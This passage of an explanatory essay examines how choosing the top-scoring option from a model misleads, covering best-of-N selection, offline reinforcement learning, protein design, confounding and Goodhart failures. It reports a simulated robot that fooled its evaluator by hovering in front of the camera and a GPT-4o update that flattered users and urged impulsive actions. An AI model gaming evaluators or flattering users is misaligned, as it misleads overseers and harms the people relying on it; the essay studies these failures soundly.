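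When high scores are rare, the method weights candidates almost exponentially by score, because gentler weights would seldom select the best ones. When high scores are common, strongly favouring the top candidates gains less, so the method moves towards the linear weights of inference-time pessimism. It estimates κ from about the top √N scores, or 32 in a pool of 1,024.

Hsu and colleagues tested pools of 1 to 1,024 answers with three language models and several reward models. As the pools grew, best-of-N tended to lose accuracy and inference-time pessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher peaks than inference-time pessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate of κ can be noisy in pools smaller than 50, and that the formula linking κ to the strength of selection is a rule of thumb.

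A deeper limitation is that Hsu and colleagues measure the tail of the scores, whereas the danger in Kwa and colleagues' argument comes from the tail of the errors. An accurate reward model scoring answers to an easy prompt can produce exactly the same scores as a faulty one that overrates many bad answers. The adaptive method would treat both cases the same way, although only the faulty model calls for restraint.

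### Large pools in robot control

A robot can choose from a much larger pool with almost no extra computing time. *GEM*, the offline reinforcement learning method that combines sampling with pessimism, took 1.25 milliseconds to choose an action with one sampled candidate and 1.33 milliseconds with 2,048. On simulated walking tasks and one group of mazes, its average score rose with the pool size up to about 1,024 candidates and then levelled off.

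*GEM* ranks candidates by a lower confidence bound plus a support term, which is higher for actions that resemble recorded ones. To measure each part's contribution at N = 1,024, the paper removed one at a time without retraining the networks. It counted a choice as poorly supported if its log-probability under a model of the recorded behaviour was more than two standard deviations below the pool's average.

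| Version | Average score | Poorly supported choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.9 | 0.7% |
| Without the support term | 65.3 | 21.7% |
| Without pessimism | 74.8 | 0.9% |
| Candidates drawn from the model of recorded behaviour | 79.9 | 1.4% |

If the log-probabilities in a pool were normally distributed, a random choice would be poorly supported about 2% of the time. Without the support term, the rate was almost ten times as high, so maximisation strongly favoured unusual actions. The remaining pessimism did not prevent this, perhaps because the value estimates shared errors, as the seller's decision trees did.

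Removing pessimism had a smaller average effect, which varied widely between tasks. The last row is encouraging for the sampling remedy, because candidates drawn from a model of past behaviour did at least as well as those from *GEM*'s own sampler, which favours actions with high estimated values. But small differences in this table mean little, since *GEM* scored 37.0 on one maze in the paper's main comparison and 1.0 in another table for the same pool size. The jump in poorly supported choices is stronger evidence than the score differences.

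A larger pool can also lead to the selection of infeasible candidates that a learned feasibility filter wrongly accepts, even when the filter's average error is small, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*.

### When a larger pool is worth having

Doubling a pool of N candidates moves the typical choice from about the top 1/N of scores to the top 1/(2N). This improves the choice if candidates in the narrower group are better on average, and worsens it if they are worse. The model's overall accuracy doesn't show which is true, because the narrower group contributes so little to it.

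For the seller with past prices between $60 and $100, no pool is too large, because the decision tree's error is small at every price the sampler can propose. The tree's highest estimate in that range is for a price just under $80. Even if the seller scores every past price, the search can at worst choose that one, whose true value is about $56, only 25 cents below the best possible. But if the 10,000 or so records include the mistyped price of $1,000 from the earlier example, the tree's estimate for it is $550, so the search chooses it whenever the sampler draws it. The chance of drawing it rises from 0.1% with ten candidates to 63% with 10,000.

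The seller could find the typing error by looking at the top scorers. More generally, a decision-maker needs to know the true values of some candidates whose scores are as extreme as the top scores in the larger pool. To estimate the effect of N efficiently from such measurements, Gao et al. and Aouad et al. score one large pool, obtain the true value of every candidate in it, and calculate the average result of taking the top scorer from every possible smaller pool.

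This method uses the data well but can't provide information about scores nobody has checked. With 1,000 measured candidates, the estimate for N = 100 puts about 65% of its weight on the ten highest scorers, and the estimate for N = 1,000 depends entirely on the highest scorer. The measurements contain no direct evidence about a pool of 100,000.

Without such measurements, a decision-maker can't tell from the scores whether a larger pool is helping. The average top score rises with N even when the true value falls, and the KL divergence depends only on N. Keeping the pool small is then safer, as is using a rule that limits how much more likely any action can become, however many candidates the rule examines.

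## How much is lost by staying close to recorded actions

A rule that keeps choices close to past behaviour also limits how much they can improve on it. If the sampler never proposes an action, that action can't be chosen, however large the pool, and the best action may be one that nobody has tried. Engineers and drug designers search for new designs because they expect some to outperform every recorded one.

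Suppose the seller had only charged between $20 and $40, prices so low that everyone buys. The best recorded price, $40, earns $40, while the truly optimal price, $75, earns $56.25. A seller who chose perfectly among past prices would still have a regret of $16.25.

More generally, let v* be the value of the best action of all, v_S the value of the best action that a restriction allows, and v(c) the value of the chosen action. Then

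regret = (v* − v_S) + (v_S − v(c))

The first term is the loss from the restriction itself, and the second is the loss from choosing badly within it. Tightening the restriction can't lower the first term, but it usually lowers the second. The decision-maker can't calculate the first term from the records, because it depends on actions that aren't in them.

Small steps away from the recorded actions may not be enough to find better ones. *How far can you go?* (2026), a review of protein engineering, explains that a natural protein has usually evolved to a local peak, so about half of all single mutations make it worse. Finding a higher peak can require several changes at once.

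### New combinations and new parts

An untried action may combine familiar parts in a new way, or it may contain a part that isn't in the records. Suppose a shop earns $10 a day from a small red bottle, $14 from a large red one and $12 from a small blue one. If size and colour contribute separately to earnings, a large blue bottle should earn 14 + 12 − 10 = $16 a day, although the shop has never sold one. The records contain no information about how making a bottle green would affect earnings.

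*Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (Gelman, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of extrapolation on 11 sets of protein measurements. It scored each model by the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the measurements, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| What the training data lacked | Typical rank correlation |
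|---|---|
| Variants with more than one mutation | above 0.75 for most trained models |
| The particular mutations in the test | 0.70 to 0.78 for the five best methods |
| Any mutation at the tested positions | 0.65 and 0.59 for the two best methods |
| Any variant better than the natural protein | below 0.3 on most data sets |

Even a linear model predicted combinations well, which suggests that the effects of mutations mostly add up. The last row is the most worrying for a designer, who usually wants a protein better than every example. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the ways to break a protein differ from the ways to improve it, so a model that has learned to predict damage may be poor at predicting improvements.

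Knowledge from outside the records can help a model predict outcomes for actions with parts that the records don't contain. *Overcoming Extrapolation Challenges of Deep Learning by Incorporating Physics* (2025) reports that adding physical features to the inputs generally improved predictions for unseen types of mutation, especially in simple models.

### What a fixed set of records can support

A model can be accurate on average and still be useless for finding the best action. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three proofs of this by Balkanski and co-authors. One concerns problems like choosing sites for a fixed number of clinics to serve as many people as possible. A planner who can look up the true coverage of any plan can reach at least 63% of the maximum by repeatedly choosing the site that adds the most coverage.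 An analyst can also learn from sample plans to predict the coverage of almost all similar plans very accurately.

Yet no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum from sample plans alone if the number of samples grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sites. This holds wherever the samples come from. In the hard cases, the best plan depends on a hidden grouping of the sites, and the samples almost never reveal the part of it that matters. These are worst cases, but they are hard only because the planner cannot test new plans.

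Qian and colleagues then prove that the model needs to be accurate only at the plans that the search evaluates while running on the model. If a planner chooses ten sites out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible choices, but the one-at-a-time rule evaluates only 955 plans. With perfect predictions for those 955 plans, their formula guarantees 65% of the maximum. The guarantee falls to 59% if the predictions can be wrong by 1%, and to 30% if they can be wrong by 10%. They prove similar results for another search rule and for gradient descent on bowl-shaped functions, where the model's slopes have to be accurate along the path.

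Staying near the data is one way to meet this condition, because an analyst can check the model there against records left out of its training. A model with the right structure can also be accurate along a path that leaves the data, but that path depends on the model's errors, so nobody can confirm in advance that the condition holds.

Qian and colleagues also propose a practical method that links recorded designs into paths of gradual improvement, trains a generator on the paths and uses it to extend them. They acknowledge that the theorems motivate the method but don't formally imply that it works, and that they have not rigorously verified the theorems' conditions. On all five tasks tested from Design-Bench, the benchmark used to test conservative objective models, the method's best proposal beat the best recorded design. The normalised score rose from 0.439 to 0.956 for short DNA sequences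 and from 0.884 to 0.955 for a walking robot. These gains show that restricting the choice to recorded designs can mean missing much better ones, although some improvement was always possible because the benchmark withholds the best designs.

### Distance from the data to the best designs

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that a designer needs a correct ranking more than accurate values. They call a design near-optimal if its value is within a chosen margin of the maximum. The ranking error is the chance that a model scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one. Their main result has the form

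ranking error ≤ training error + complexity + sampling error + L · (d + s)

Here d is the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the region the data cover, and s combines terms for the spread of the data and for how well the data represent the worse designs. The result assumes that the ranking loss changes smoothly, and L limits how fast it can change from one design to the next. More records of the same kind reduce the sampling error but leave d almost unchanged.

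Lyu and colleagues conclude from an upper bound on the ranking error that the error stays large unless the near-optimal designs are close to the data. This doesn't follow, because an upper bound allows a large error without requiring one. In their test on a function with three peaks, they trained models on the worst 60% of the sampled points. A model trained to rank good points above bad ones recovered all three peaks, while a model trained to minimise squared error did not. Ranking errors did increase with distance from the data, so their general warning about designs far from the data is reasonable.

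A low ranking error also doesn't make an exhaustive search safe. If one worse design in 1,000 outscores every good one, the ranking error is only 0.1%, but the search still picks a bad design. A restricted search would probably avoid that design, but if d is large, it would miss the good ones too.

### A lower bound for each untried candidate

A model trained only to rank produces scores with no fixed scale, so a laboratory can't use them to judge whether an untried design is good enough to build. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, makes that judgment in a separate step. Any search method can propose candidates, and the procedure accepts one only if a lower bound on its measured result reaches a target.

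The bound is conformal, meaning that it comes from the model's errors on a separate set of measured designs and doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution. For each of these calibration designs, the analyst calculates

s_i = (μ(x_i) − y_i) / σ(x_i)

where μ is the prediction, σ the model's estimate of its own uncertainty and y the measured result. A high s_i means a large overestimate. Suppose there are 99 calibration designs, and let q be the 90th lowest value of s. If a new candidate comes from the same distribution, its own s is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q. With at least that probability, therefore,

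y ≥ μ(x) − q · σ(x)

Optimised candidates come from a different distribution than the calibration designs, so Choi gives more weight to calibration designs that the search would favour. The weight is proportional to exp(μ(x)/T), which is correct if the candidates follow the KL-penalised rule described earlier, with T in place of λ. If a candidate has more than 10% of the total weight, the bound becomes minus infinity and the procedure rejects it.

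Choi tested the method on an artificial problem with training data between −1.5 and 1.5 and candidates between 1.55 and 3.0. The true function has a peak near 1.85 and a dip near 2.58, which the model overvalues. Choi's formulas give true values of about 1.71 at the peak and 0.42 in the dip, but predictions of 2.03 and 1.76. Both predictions exceed the target of 1.45. The value of σ is 0.17 at the peak and 0.44 in the dip. With a q of 3.1, for example, the lower bounds would be 1.50 and 0.40, so only the peak would pass.

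Choi compared three acceptance rules at the 90% level, using 300 candidates in each of 40 runs:

| Rule | Candidates accepted | Accepted candidates that met the target | Lower bounds that held | Average true value of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction reaches the target | 100% | 41.0% | no bound | 1.150 |
| Conformal bound with equal weights | 50.0% | 77.3% | 41.6% | 1.555 |
| Conformal bound with Choi's weights | 16.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 1.688 |

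Almost all the candidates that Choi's rule accepted met the target, but it rejected about six in ten of all the candidates that met it. At the 80% level, it accepted 28.5% of candidates, of which 97.5% met the target, but it still rejected about a third of all those that met it. At the 95% level, it accepted about one candidate in 300.

The guarantee assumes that a given design would produce the same distribution of results now as when the records were made. The analyst also can't use the calibration results to train the model, propose candidates or set the weights. The most demanding assumptions are that the weights are exactly right and that the calibration data cover every region the candidates come from.

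All the candidates in this test lie outside the training interval. The model overestimates by at most about one σ within that interval, compared with about three in the dip, so calibration designs from the training interval could not have revealed the larger error. Because the procedure requires some measurements from the region where it certifies candidates, it can't replace the first trials in an unmeasured region.

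Choi also supplied the correct T, because estimating it made most of the bounds useless. Choi's claim that the method fails cautiously is true only if the estimate of T is too low. An estimate that is too high makes the weights more equal, and bounds with equal weights held only 41.6% of the time.

The guarantee also applies to a candidate when it is proposed, before the procedure accepts or rejects it. At the 90% level, 30 of 300 bounds could fail, and all 30 could belong to the roughly 50 candidates that the procedure accepts.

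### Proteins built at increasing distances

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Freschlin, Fahlberg and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly real designs fail as they move away from the training data. The experiment used GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies, and models trained on variants with one or two mutations. Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in detail in a preprint with the same title.

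The researchers used eight models to search for high-scoring variants with exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations. They selected 41 designs for each model and number of mutations, or 1,968 in all. They then produced the proteins in yeast cells and measured whether each one reached the cell surface, which usually requires it to fold, and whether it bound to the antibody.

| Model | Designs with 5 or 10 mutations | More distant designs |
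|---|---|---|
| Linear model and simple neural network | Nearly all bound more strongly than the natural protein | Increasingly failed to fold or bind |
| Single convolutional networks and a graph network, which look for patterns across the protein | Some bound, but few of those with 10 mutations bound more strongly than the natural protein | Often folded, some even with 50 mutations, but did not bind |
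| Ensembles of 100 convolutional networks | About as good as the simple models | A few designs with 20 mutations bound weakly |

A protein that doesn't fold is like an infeasible action, while one that folds but doesn't bind is like a feasible action that was overvalued. The choice of model therefore affected how the distant designs failed, as well as how often.

The 100 convolutional networks differed only in their random starting values. They agreed closely on variants with up to two mutations but diverged on variants with more. One ensemble used their median prediction, and another used the more pessimistic 5th percentile. Both worked well at 5 and 10 mutations, so much of the benefit probably came from averaging out the errors of single networks. The pessimistic ensemble was the best overall because it also produced some working designs with 20 mutations.

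GB1 may be a favourable case, because it was the only data set on which all the trained models in Gelman and colleagues' comparison predicted better-than-natural variants reasonably well. *Machine Learning*, a commentary on work with fluorescent proteins, describes a neural network that jumped straight to a distant peak, but the method worked better for one protein than for two of its relatives.

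Gelman and colleagues also compared new combinations of previously measured mutations with new mutations in the laboratory. They trained a model on millions of physical simulations and then on 64 measured variants of green fluorescent protein. When they allowed only mutations found in those variants, all five designs with 5 mutations fluoresced, as did all five with 10. When they allowed only mutations absent from those variants, four of five designs with 5 mutations fluoresced, but only two of five with 10. Only one of 20 randomly chosen variants fluoresced.

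Groups of five are small, but the results fit the idea that recombining familiar parts is safer than adding new ones. But none of the designs was brighter than the natural protein, so the experiment is better evidence that untried designs can work than that they can outperform existing proteins.

Broader knowledge can sometimes let designers move much further from recorded actions. In *Zero-shot design of drug-binding proteins via neural iterative selection−expansion*, Fry, Slaw and Polizzi (2026) combined a network that designs protein sequences with one that predicts structures, and created proteins from scratch that bind to small molecules. A sampler limited to variants of one known protein would never have proposed these proteins.

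### Missed gains and false promises

An untried action that would gain G if it works and lose L if it fails is worth taking when its chance of success exceeds L/(G + L). Trying the action on a small scale first can greatly reduce L.

Suppose the seller who has never charged more than $40 is considering $75, and believes that the new price will either earn $56.25 per customer or attract nobody. Switching the next 1,000 customers at once would gain $16,250 or lose $40,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 71%. Offering the new price to 20 customers first risks only $800. If the seller will switch a further 1,000 customers after a successful trial, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify the trial.

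Overoptimistic predictions also do less harm when several candidates are tested. If each design independently has a 40% chance of working, as two successes out of five would suggest, five designs give a 92% chance of at least one success. Even at 1% per design, 100 designs give a 63% chance. A laboratory that can build 100 designs cheaply should therefore accept many that will fail, since a strict rule would reject too many good ones.

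A doctor choosing a single treatment can't discard the failures in this way. If even a trial could do serious harm, as with an untested dose of a toxic drug, L stays large and a familiar treatment is usually the better choice, though a better one may exist. For high-risk settings, Lyu and colleagues suggest methods that can decline to recommend a design.

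## Errors that remain when every candidate is feasible and familiar

Expected utility can overstate the value of a familiar treatment too. Even if doctors have given the treatment thousands of times and the model predicts its recorded results almost perfectly, the records can give a biased estimate of its effect, and the utility function may omit something that matters.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

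*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. For a decision-maker with an outcome model, the proxy is an action's predicted value and the goal is its true value.

- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy also selects for noise. This is the optimizer's curse.
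- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds, as when a search leaves the support.
- **Causal:** the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the relationship.
- **Adversarial:** people with other goals exploit the proxy or change their behaviour because of it.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures. Choosing only familiar candidates mainly prevents extremal failures, and keeping the pool small limits regressional ones. Causal and adversarial failures can still occur with actions that people have taken thousands of times.

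*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't resemble what Goodhart originally described. The categories are still useful here because the failures they describe need different remedies.

### A discount that does nothing

Suppose half of a shop's customers are loyal and buy 60% of the time, and the rest buy 30% of the time, with or without a discount. The staff recognise the loyal customers and give discounts only to them, but don't record who is loyal. A model fitted to the shop's records predicts that 60% of customers will buy if everyone gets a discount. In fact, 45% would buy, the same as if nobody got one.

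If the product costs $50 and the discount is $5, the revenue per customer is:

| Policy | Model's prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for everyone | $27.00 | $20.25 |
| Discount for no one | $15.00 | $22.50 |
| Staff decide as before | $21.00 | $21.00 |

The model recommends a discount for everyone, which results in a disappointment of $6.75 and a regret of $2.25. The action is feasible and appears in half of the records, so a sampler of past actions will often propose it. With a million records, the standard error of the 60% figure is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a penalty for ordinary statistical uncertainty has almost no effect. A check on records left out of training would also find a rate of about 60%.

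Loyalty is a confounder, a factor that affects both the action and the outcome. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, explain the error by distinguishing two probabilities. If z is the hidden factor, they are

p(y | x, a) = Σ_z p(y | x, a, z) · p(z | x, a)

p(y | x, do(a)) = Σ_z p(y | x, a, z) · p(z | x)

The notation do(a) means that the decision-maker imposes action a regardless of z. Everyone who received a discount was loyal, so the first formula gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.3 = 60%. The second uses the shares of loyal and other customers in the whole population, giving 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45%. The shop needs the 45% figure, but its model has learned the 60% one.

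Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that causal failures disappear if we sample a case with a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce one. A customer drawn at random from those who received discounts does have a 60% chance of buying. But a candidate sampler doesn't prevent causal failures, because it draws only the action from the records, and the shop then applies that action to customers who would never have received it.

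More records of the same kind don't help either, because a world where discounts work and all customers are alike would produce exactly the same records, and in that world the model's predictions would be correct. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) call this uncertainty "delphic" in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* and show that it can remain even with infinite data. They train several models that fit the records under different assumptions about the hidden factor, then penalise actions whose estimated values differ between models.

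In a simple version, the shop scores each policy by the lower of the two values in its row. The scores are $20.25, $15 and $21, so the shop lets the staff decide as before. This reduces regret from $2.25 to $1.50, although the shop never learns that the discount is useless. Pessimism can help with confounding, but only if the set of models includes one in which loyalty explains the sales.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the analyst assumes a limit on the hidden factor's influence and calculates the range of values a policy could have. If the range is wide, the shop needs a different kind of data.

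### What randomisation and measurement repair

If the shop tosses a coin to decide who gets a discount, loyal customers are no more likely than others to receive one. Then p(z | x, a) equals p(z | x), and the two formulas agree. About 45% of customers in each group would buy, so the false gain of 30 percentage points would disappear.

Recording loyalty can also help. The analyst estimates the effect of a discount separately for loyal and other customers, then averages the results according to each group's share of the population. In the example, however, no other customer ever received a discount, so the analyst has no data for estimating its effect on them. Once loyalty is recorded, the causal error that was hidden shows up as a lack of support. If the staff had given discounts to 90% of loyal customers and 10% of the others, the unadjusted purchase rates would be 57% with a discount and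 33% without, and adjusting for loyalty would give 45% for both.

Garrabrant struggled to find realistic examples of naive causal errors, which he thought people often avoid, and suggested someone who eats caviar to become rich. Advertising provides more realistic examples. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) examines eBay's advertisements on search engines. A conventional analysis put the return on investment at over 4,100%, or over 1,400% after allowing for time and place. eBay then stopped most of these advertisements for a random 30% of its American traffic for 60 days. The estimated return from this experiment was −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%). The advertisements attracted new and infrequent customers, but most of the money was spent on advertising to frequent customers, whose purchases it did not affect.

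Even very detailed records may omit the confounders that matter. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, compared 663 advertising experiments at Facebook with estimates that adjusted for more than 5,000 facts about each user:

| Outcome | Median increase in the experiments | Median estimate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% |
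| Purchases | 5% | 24% |

These estimates come from the better of the two statistical methods Gordon and colleagues tried. They blame the data more than the models, because advertising platforms don't usually keep full details of the auctions that decide who sees each advertisement.

### A utility that leaves something out

A randomised test shows how an action affects the measured outcome, which may not be the one that matters. Suppose a call centre randomly assigns two familiar sales scripts. The polite script earns $20 per call and the pushy one $23, but the pushy script also drives away one customer in ten, and each lost customer costs $50 in future sales. Its true value is therefore $18 per call. If the utility counts only revenue from the call, the manager will choose the pushy script even with a perfect outcome model.

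If the model already predicts how many customers will leave, the manager can correct the choice by accounting for those departures in the utility, without retraining the model. If nobody recorded the departures, the manager first needs new data.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a general version of this problem. Its example is a website that recommends content. The website's true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100.

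Suppose that none of the quantities can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The website optimises only revenue and engagement. This helps at first, raising the total to 20 when all four quantities equal 5. If the website continues, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, while diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total is then only 14.1, although the proxy (revenue plus engagement) has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

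Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted quantity can fall far enough. Their model makes the strong assumption that reducing one quantity always makes it possible to increase another. It may not hold if, for example, unhappy users leave the website. Lower well-being would then also reduce advertising revenue, so optimising revenue would partly protect well-being.

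### Prediction and valuation in a single score

With an outcome model, a decision-maker can check the predictions and the utility separately. A reward model combines them into a single score, so a high score for a bad answer is harder to diagnose. The model may have wrongly predicted that people would like the answer, or people may like it even though it is bad.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it looked to the human evaluator as if it had succeeded. A reward model could predict that evaluator's approval perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

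Showing the answer to new raters can help identify the error. If they dislike it, the reward model's prediction was wrong, and their ratings can help correct it. If they like it for the same bad reason, adding their ratings to the training data reinforces the mistake.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

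The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released the update because of their reactions. None of its release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

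This looks mainly like an error of valuation. Users liked the new model in the A/B test, so the problem was probably not just that training had overestimated how much they would like it. The test relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which supports this interpretation. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how much each contributed.

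In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this case is closest to a causal failure. Users often approve of an answer because it is helpful, but training can increase approval through flattery without making answers more helpful.

### When people respond to the rule

Even a good measure can fail once people know that decisions depend on it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

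In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this kind of response with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app recorded how participants used their phones, and a model used the records to guess characteristics such as income, much as some digital lenders do to assess borrowers. Participants could earn money if the app classified them as, say, high earners. When participants learned the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average.

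Björkegren and colleagues also paid participants to change certain habits, to find out how hard each one was to manipulate. For example, sending more texts was easier than receiving more calls. A rule that accounted for these differences lost only about 8% of its performance. A check for unfamiliar inputs might not have helped, because someone imitating a high earner may produce an ordinary pattern of phone use.

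People can also make a prediction wrong without trying to manipulate it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that causes a traffic jam by recommending the fastest route. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. The app's prediction of 17 minutes for the side road is accurate for the usual 100 cars, but if the app sends 1,000 drivers that way, the drive takes 35.

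Customers' expectations can bias even a randomised price test. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) considers a seller who randomly switches between the normal price and a slightly lower one. Customers who expect the lower price to return may wait for it, which reduces sales at the normal price and makes demand look more sensitive to price than it is.

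Let q be the probability of the lower price in each period, and let γ measure patience, so that a customer with γ = 0.9 values a benefit in the next period at 90% of the same benefit now. If all customers are equally patient and the seller counts only purchases by customers who have just arrived, the usual estimate of price sensitivity is too high by a factor of

1 + qγ/(1 − γ)

With q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 5.5. The seller might then cut the price when raising it would increase revenue. A longer test doesn't remove the bias, and Wu and colleagues prove that no analysis of a two-price test can remove it when γ is unknown. Adding a third price solves the problem in their model, because the seller can compare the price steps to work out how much of the difference in sales comes from waiting.

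*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) reports evidence that recent offers affect real customers. Each day for 11 days, 150,000 people received a random discount of 12% to 20%. Customers whose best recent discount had been larger were generally less likely to buy. The effect of offering a discount once may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of offering it every week.

### How far past practice limits the damage

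Staying close to past practice can still limit the harm from an omitted value. For example, the 1/q limit on a quantilizer's expected harm applies even to harm that nobody thought to measure.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that staying close to a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, can also guarantee an improvement if the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under that policy. In traffic control, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally.

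The reasoning is simplest if we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Then

proxy = r · true reward + √(1 − r²) · remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Let μ be the base distribution and π the new one. Their chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ_a μ(a) · (π(a)/μ(a) − 1)²

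By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average remainder under π is at most √χ². Therefore

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

For a quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q, χ² is 1/q − 1. If the proxy is normally distributed under the base policy and r = 0.9, the results in standard deviations are:

| q | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
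| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

Choosing from the top tenth guarantees an improvement, but choosing from the top hundredth could lead to a substantial loss. In long tasks, the comparison has to cover the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because a few small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this comparison in traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar management and language-model training, and the penalties improved true performance in all four.

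*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more pessimistic approach by training against a whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

This protection also limits improvement. If the content recommendation website had to keep diversity and well-being at their initial values of 7, the total would stay at 16 and could not reach 20.

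Confounding can also remove the protection altogether. Suppose one patient in ten has an allergy that makes a certain drug fatal. Doctors ask about the allergy and never give the drug to those patients, but they don't record the answers. Half of all patients have received the drug, and it has harmed none of them. A rule that gives the drug to everyone would kill one patient in ten, but the bound calculated from the records would put expected harm at zero, because the rule only doubles the overall probability of receiving the drug. The bound is valid only if it compares probabilities for patients with the same allergy status, and for allergic patients the rule raises the probability from zero to one.

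## Whether prediction accuracy is enough or chosen actions must be tested

Before acting, a decision-maker may want evidence that the chosen action will deliver its predicted value. The usual evidence is the model's accuracy on records not used in training. But that accuracy is an average over many actions, and the decision depends on the one ranked first.

### A nearly perfect model that makes the worst choice

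Suppose a shop wants to stock the best of 1,000 new products. Half would earn $100 a week and half would earn nothing. A model predicts all their earnings exactly, except that it predicts $110 for one worthless product. A common measure of accuracy is

R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − true value)² / Σ(true value − average true value)²

R² is 1 if every prediction is exact, and 0 if the predictions are no better than using the average for every product. The single error adds 110² = 12,100 to the upper sum. The lower sum is 1,000 × 50² = 2,500,000, so R² is 0.995. Yet the argmax is the worthless product. Two other models show how little R² reveals about the choice:

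| Model | R² | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, except for one worthless product predicted at $110 | 0.995 | $110 | $100 |
| Wrong by $3.48 on every product, at random too high or too low | 0.995 | $3.48 | $0 |
| Predicts three times the true value of every product | −7 | $200 | $0 |

Ma and Zhao, in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, use constructions like these to prove that a model with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can make the worst possible choice, and that one with a hugely negative R² can make the best. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, prove a related result for series of decisions. To choose optimally, a model only has to rank the right action first in every situation. The third model in the table, for example, ranks the products correctly even though its forecast of $300 is useless. The model that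 fits the data best may not rank the right action first.

If the shop checked 100 products at random, it would miss the first model's error 90% of the time, but it would find the error by checking only the product that the model ranked first.

### Accuracy and decisions in practice

Researchers have found less extreme versions of this problem in working systems. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the results of possible movements in simulated control tasks. Part of a model's error is common to all the movements, and part differs between them. Suppose two movements have true results of 10 and 12. Predictions of 20 and 22 are far off but rank the movements correctly, while predictions of 11.5 and 10.5 are much closer but rank them wrongly.

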